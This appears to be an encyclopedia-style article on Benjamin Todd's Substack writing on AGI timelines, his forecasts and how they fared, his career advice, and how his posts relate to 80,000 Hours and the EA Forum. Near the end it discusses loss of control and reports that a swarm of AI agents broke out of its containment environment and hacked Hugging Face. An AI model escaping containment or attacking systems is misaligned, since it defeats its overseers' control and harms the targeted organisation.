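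One reader argued that AI companies' own revenue projections were too modest for AGI to be close. Anthropic reportedly expected $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029. Todd thought Anthropic's figure fitted his view but admitted that OpenAI's was harder to reconcile with it. Revenue then grew much faster than projected. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Todd now extends the trend to $10 trillion around 2030, which he thinks only something close to AGI could earn. This projection is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because revenue can keep tripling only if the models keep improving, which is the point in dispute.

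People who expect AGI to take decades also argue that thinking alone achieves little, because innovation comes from learning by doing throughout the economy, which would require robots and time. Todd replies that most such bottlenecks look possible to overcome but could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

### How the extrapolations turned out

In October 2026 Todd scored his predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Where he was wrong, he had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The 2025 article had projected a time horizon of about six hours for the end of 2026, but by September the best models had passed 16 hours, at least four doublings in 18 months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with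 roughly 210 historically. Progress since then has been at least about that fast. The horizon for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was only about three hours, but Todd thought it was on track to reach the six he had predicted for the end of the year.

AI advanced fastest in mathematics. In his spring 2025 article, Todd projected that AI would score between 50 per cent and saturation by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. On a forecasting panel that August he was more cautious, predicting 32 per cent for that date and 97 per cent for 2030. The score reached 94 per cent in September 2026, closer to his rough extrapolation in the article than to his formal forecast. He had also given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics,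 by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054.

Todd blamed two mistakes. He had often assumed a pace midway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster one continued. He had also thought about scores in percentage points, although under steady exponential progress a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as one from 10 to 20.

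His title goes too far, at least for 2025. When Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for that year, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual result was 40.7. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 points too low on one measure of hacking skill. Todd was also right that most of the economy would carry on as normal. The biggest surprises came in maths and coding, where answers are easy to check and even his critics expected fast progress. Those surprises therefore do little to settle the argument about messy work.

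### What readers should do

Todd intended the AGI article as the opening of a careers guide for people who want to help AI go well. He told one reader that, in his experience, nothing makes people take the risks more seriously than believing powerful AI might arrive soon. Asked whether this might also lead people to work on speeding up AI, he said he expected the guide to add proportionally far more people to safety work.

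*Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?*, posted on 29 April 2025, appeals directly to readers to change careers. Todd put the number of people working on the risks at under 10,000 and suggested that about 100 hours of reading and conversations could be enough to make the switch. In a field this small, one more capable person can matter a lot. But he had reported in May 2024 that the field had many junior people and too few mentors and managers, so the case is stronger for an experienced manager than for a new graduate. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours claimed to have helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risks.

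Many more readers liked *How not to lose your job to AI*, published on 24 June for people staying in ordinary work. Todd argued that when AI takes over part of a job, the rest can become more valuable because it now limits output. He recommended skills that AI is slow to learn, that companies need to deploy AI, that produce things people would want far more of if they were cheaper, or that few other workers can learn quickly. Examples include leading a team and using AI to solve real problems. This is sound advice while automation is partial, but it would stop working if AI could also do the remaining parts, which by Todd's own timeline might be only a few years off.

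### Is it here yet, and is it speeding up?

By spring 2026, people on X were claiming that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued that they were not. Most definitions require AI to match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but models were superhuman at some and worse than almost everyone at others. They could not manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or learn from experience for longer than about a week. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on a test by Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others, which covers ten cognitive abilities and sets the human level at 100 per cent. It was near human level in reading and maths but far below it in memory and speed. AI also clearly did not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

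Todd worried that calling existing systems AGI would make people complacent, because they would conclude that AGI had come and little had changed. He preferred to name specific milestones, and he watched most closely for the automation of AI research, which he defined as the point where losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the human researchers. He gave this about a 25 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

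A few weeks later, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether that process had begun. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos, which had dramatic hacking abilities, two months later. Todd thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was "too early to tell".

Stronger evidence came in November, when METR reported on its investigation inside Anthropic. The main finding, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires a doubling plausibly due to AI.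 In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) judged that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report.

If METR is right, the acceleration Todd suspected in the spring was probably real, and 25 per cent now looks low. A doubling would still fall short of his milestone, because Anthropic could have gained that much from AI while depending on its human researchers for the rest. The lower end of METR's range would be a much smaller change.

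Faster progress leaves less time to solve the problem Todd described in his other spring post, *Four reasons it's hard to make AI do what we want*. He wrote that AI companies are building systems to pursue long-term goals with little oversight, and that none can fully explain how those systems work or guarantee how they will behave. He asked readers to picture 100 chimps trying to control 10,000 humans, and then billions of humans trying to control trillions of AIs that think 100 times faster. The comparison conveys how badly a loss of control could go, but not how likely it is, since chimps did not design or train humans. The AI scientist Yann LeCun relies on something like that difference when he calls the problem ordinary engineering that people will eventually solve. Todd granted that LeCun might be right, but argued that existing systems already showed signs of the problem. A few months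 later, a swarm of AI agents broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

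## How posts move between the Substack, 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum

Much of Todd's writing about AI has appeared in more than one place. His December 2024 post on funding appeared first on his Substack and later on the 80,000 Hours site, while *The case for AGI by 2030* appeared on the 80,000 Hours site first and on his Substack later. Both also appeared on the EA Forum.

### The funding post

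Todd published his post about funding gaps in AI safety on both Substack and the EA Forum on 21 December 2024. 80,000 Hours put a copy on its site in January 2025. The copy opens with a notice that Todd wrote the post "in his personal capacity", with a link to the Substack, and ends with an invitation to subscribe to his newsletter.

80,000 Hours gave no reason for the notice, but it probably wanted one because the post suggested particular groups for donors to consider and questioned some of Open Philanthropy's choices. In a footnote to the forum version, Todd added that he was not speaking for the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Jaan Tallinn either. He changed little else between versions. The forum version uses the abbreviation "OP" before giving Open Philanthropy's full name, while the copy on the 80,000 Hours site gives the name when it first mentions Good Ventures and has a few extra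 words about what two European groups do.

Several forum commenters were looking for donors. Someone from Manifund, which gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants, offered to help anyone donating more than $50,000 a year to sponsor new grantmakers. Others advertised a list of projects needing money and a network for funding new organisations.

One reader wrote that the post had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly. When asked how they had sold the shares, they said that OpenAI arranges a sale for shareholders every year or two. The sum is close to the $250,000 that SecureBio received in the grant round Todd had described. The reader did not report having donated the money yet, or name the groups that would get it.

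### The AGI article

*The case for AGI by 2030* appeared on the Substack and the EA Forum on 6 April 2025, but Todd told a forum reader that he had first published it on 21 March. The earlier date must be when 80,000 Hours published it, since the site's archive of his work lists an item from its AI guide under March, and the article was the guide's first chapter.

Substack subscribers had therefore waited 16 days for the full text, though they had already read some of the material. Todd sent them his post about METR's time-horizon graph on 20 March and a summary of the planned guide on 22 March. The companion review of expert forecasts took a similar route. It was on the organisation's site in March, and on 9 April Todd published it on Substack as *Shortening AGI timelines* and on the forum as *What can we learn from expert AGI forecasts?*

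Todd posted the AGI article on the forum jointly with the 80,000 Hours account, so this time the organisation did put its name to his work. He also posted *The case for AGI by 2030* on LessWrong. He said there that he had spent a couple of weeks on it and wanted it to be fairly accessible while being more balanced than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicting AGI within a few years.

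The 80,000 Hours Podcast released an hour-long reading of the article as *The case for and against AGI by 2030* and referred listeners to the organisation's site for the charts and footnotes. In his introduction, Todd told them "I definitely don't think it's guaranteed to happen". By the October 2026 revision, the title had become *Will we have AGI by 2030?* The titles grew more neutral, although the article had included the case against from the start.

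### What the scores show about readers

The figures below come from Todd's Substack archive page as of 13 August 2025 and a list of his forum posts as of 8 January 2026.

| Post | Substack likes | Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for AGI as an ordinary person | 121 | not on the list |
| *How not to lose your job to AI* | 75 | not on the list |
| *Teaching AI to reason* | 67 | 140 |
| *The case for AGI by 2030* | 50 | 96 |
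| Review of expert forecasts | 23 | 25 |
| Funding gaps in AI safety | 11 | 183 |

Four of these posts have scores on both sites. The funding post ranked last of the four on Substack but first on the forum, while the other three ranked in the same order on both. According to the list of Todd's posts, his three highest-scoring forum posts since May 2024 were his summary of the catastrophic risk field (195), the funding post (183) and the one about a crash in AI stocks (174). All three are about the community's people and money, whereas the Substack favourites are advice that anybody could use. This suggests that the two audiences want different things, perhaps because many forum users donate to AI safety or work in it.

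These numbers don't measure how many people read a post, since someone who reads the email without pressing the like button isn't counted. Karma and likes are also different units, so 183 karma doesn't mean that the funding post was 17 times as popular on the forum as on Substack.

The five months between the snapshots probably matter less. The review of expert forecasts had 23 likes in August 2025 and still had 23 on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy. The Substack had over 3,000 subscribers by then. Mailing list size can't explain the gap between the funding post and the preparation post either, because Todd published them a day apart. Subscribers may have forwarded the preparation post to friends, but that would also suggest they liked it more.

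### Whom Todd writes for

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In April 2025 she complained in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that people on the forum spent far too much time on forecasts. She argued that the danger had been clear for at least two years, and that a good plan should work whether AGI comes a little sooner or later. Todd, who had posted two articles on timelines that week, joked that he felt targeted. He replied that most of the wider world had not met the arguments for short timelines and that "my pieces are aimed at them, rather than people already in the bubble". He had chosen the word "AGI" for the same reason, though he thought specific capabilities were usually a better basis for strategy.

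Elmore answered that she had not been thinking of him, and that planning a career was one of the better reasons to study timelines. They agreed on more than her title suggests, since Todd also thought people should not change their plans from month to month. He thought many should keep building skills and organisations that would produce results in the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late.

Todd posted on the effective altruism movement's own forum partly to get criticism, even if he writes for outsiders. He introduced the forum copy of *Teaching AI to reason* as an attempt to reach "a broader audience" and asked for feedback. Some of it was blunt. In an exchange in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Tim Hua objected to a chart that compared an AI system able to search the internet with models that had almost certainly taken the same test without search. Todd thought the other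 models had access too. He was more concerned that the chart's linear scale makes most progress look explosive, but he defended using such scales in some charts because new readers find them more intuitive. Hua, who had checked the original paper, still called the comparison extremely misleading.

Under Elmore's post, a commenter called titotal raised another risk of writing for outsiders. An investor who learns that AGI is close, but doesn't care about the dangers, may rush to put money into AI companies and so bring it closer. And if the forecast is wrong, people may not listen the next time. Ben West, corresponding author on a paper he thought Elmore might have had in mind, said he had worried about the same thing before publication, but that it had not really happened. In his experience, very few people sincerely believed in short timelines without being scared by them. He added that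 most venture capital firms could not afford to invest in the big AI companies anyway, and that he had noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price. He acknowledged that the people who contacted him were probably not typical.

Todd didn't answer titotal directly, but he argued under the AGI article that the guide would add proportionally more people to safety work, and that argument applies here too. He also thought being open about his views was better in the long run than controlling his message that tightly.

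Todd's point about proportions is weaker than it sounds. By his estimate, fewer than 10,000 people worked on the risks, so 500 recruits would add more than 5 per cent to their number. Another 500 readers joining the much larger AI industry would be a smaller percentage increase, but they would do just as much work. His reply is also about workers, whereas titotal was worried about money. The fear that Todd would raise a false alarm now looks less serious, because AI has since advanced faster than most of his extrapolations, though it is too early to judge his forecast for AGI itself.

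### How independent the blog is

Todd has remained president of 80,000 Hours throughout. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) still introduced him by that title in July 2026. A Hoover Institution biography from May 2026 says he writes on Substack "as president of 80,000 Hours", which seems to conflict with the "personal capacity" notice. The notice is probably the better guide to how the organisation regards his posts, since speaker biographies are often loosely worded.

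80,000 Hours also has its own official Substack, separate from Todd's. It announced this some time after March 2025 as an experiment in reposting its best articles. The organisation already had over 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and promised never to charge for its content or run advertisements in it. The two Substacks sometimes publish conflicting views. In early 2026 the organisation's Substack carried *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, in which Wiblin argued that much of the recent progress had come from letting models think for longer. He doubted that companies had enough chips to repeat those gains, whereas Todd had expected longer thinking to remain one of the drivers of progress until at least 2028. Both thought the years around 2030 would be decisive.

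However, the blog and the organisation have come to focus on similar subjects. On 20 March 2025, the day before Todd's AGI article came out, Bowerman and the organisation's account announced on the forum that *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. They thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and that little work had gone into reducing the risks. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* includes explaining why and how people can help among the priorities for 2025. Todd's guide had the same purpose. 80,000 Hours would keep its older material on other causes online.

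This upset some people. A self-described newcomer wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified, but that the lack of transparency and consultation made them wary. By their account, about 80 per cent of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI.

Todd's Substack had turned to AI well before this announcement, so he was not simply following the organisation. He may have influenced it, since he had hoped to advise on strategy as president, but Bowerman was the chief executive and there is no public account of who persuaded whom.

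Todd has other ties that matter to readers of his forecasts. According to the Hoover biography, he advises Epoch AI, whose data he often uses, and a hedge fund that focuses on AI. When a forum reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, Todd replied that he was already "heavily exposed" to them through his investments. This means he profits if investors come to share his view, though he has been open about the investments, and they are natural for someone who expects rapid progress.

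Todd's Substack and 80,000 Hours overlap most closely on his book. Penguin published a new edition of *80,000 Hours* on 28 May 2026, about ten years after Todd wrote the original. He announced it on his Substack in *I'm publishing a book* and asked subscribers to order early, because advance orders win a book more shelf space and reviews. He called it probably the best single entry point to the organisation's advice. 80,000 Hours presented it as a revised edition of "our existing career guide", and Todd said on the organisation's podcast that it contained "all of our most central and important ideas".

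The edition has three new chapters, on the skills that will be most valuable as AI advances, the most pressing AI risks, and how to make career decisions. The first is also the subject of *How not to lose your job to AI*, so some of the blog's material is probably in the book. Todd seems free to choose what he posts, and the blog doesn't read like an official publication, but in the spring of 2026 it also helped sell the organisation's main guide.

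### Cross-posting in 2026

Articles continued to appear on both the Substack and the 80,000 Hours site in 2026. Todd's Substack post *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that such loops could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. The same article is on the 80,000 Hours site, and the organisation released a 26-minute reading by an AI voice on 6 February 2026. Todd did not copy every post across. In June the organisation's archive of his work had nothing from March or April, although he published several Substack posts that spring. It did have items from January, February and May, and the May items were all chapters of the career guide. The revised AGI article shows that he was still writing for the site in October.

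Todd seems to have stopped using the forum. As of January 2026, his newest post there was the review of expert forecasts, published on 9 April 2025, and as of late April 2026 his newest comments were from spring 2025. Somebody else appears to have posted *How not to lose your job to AI* there, since a mirror of the forum has a summary of it. When the book came out, 80,000 Hours' account posted his interview, *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, on 29 May, and the post received 8 karma.
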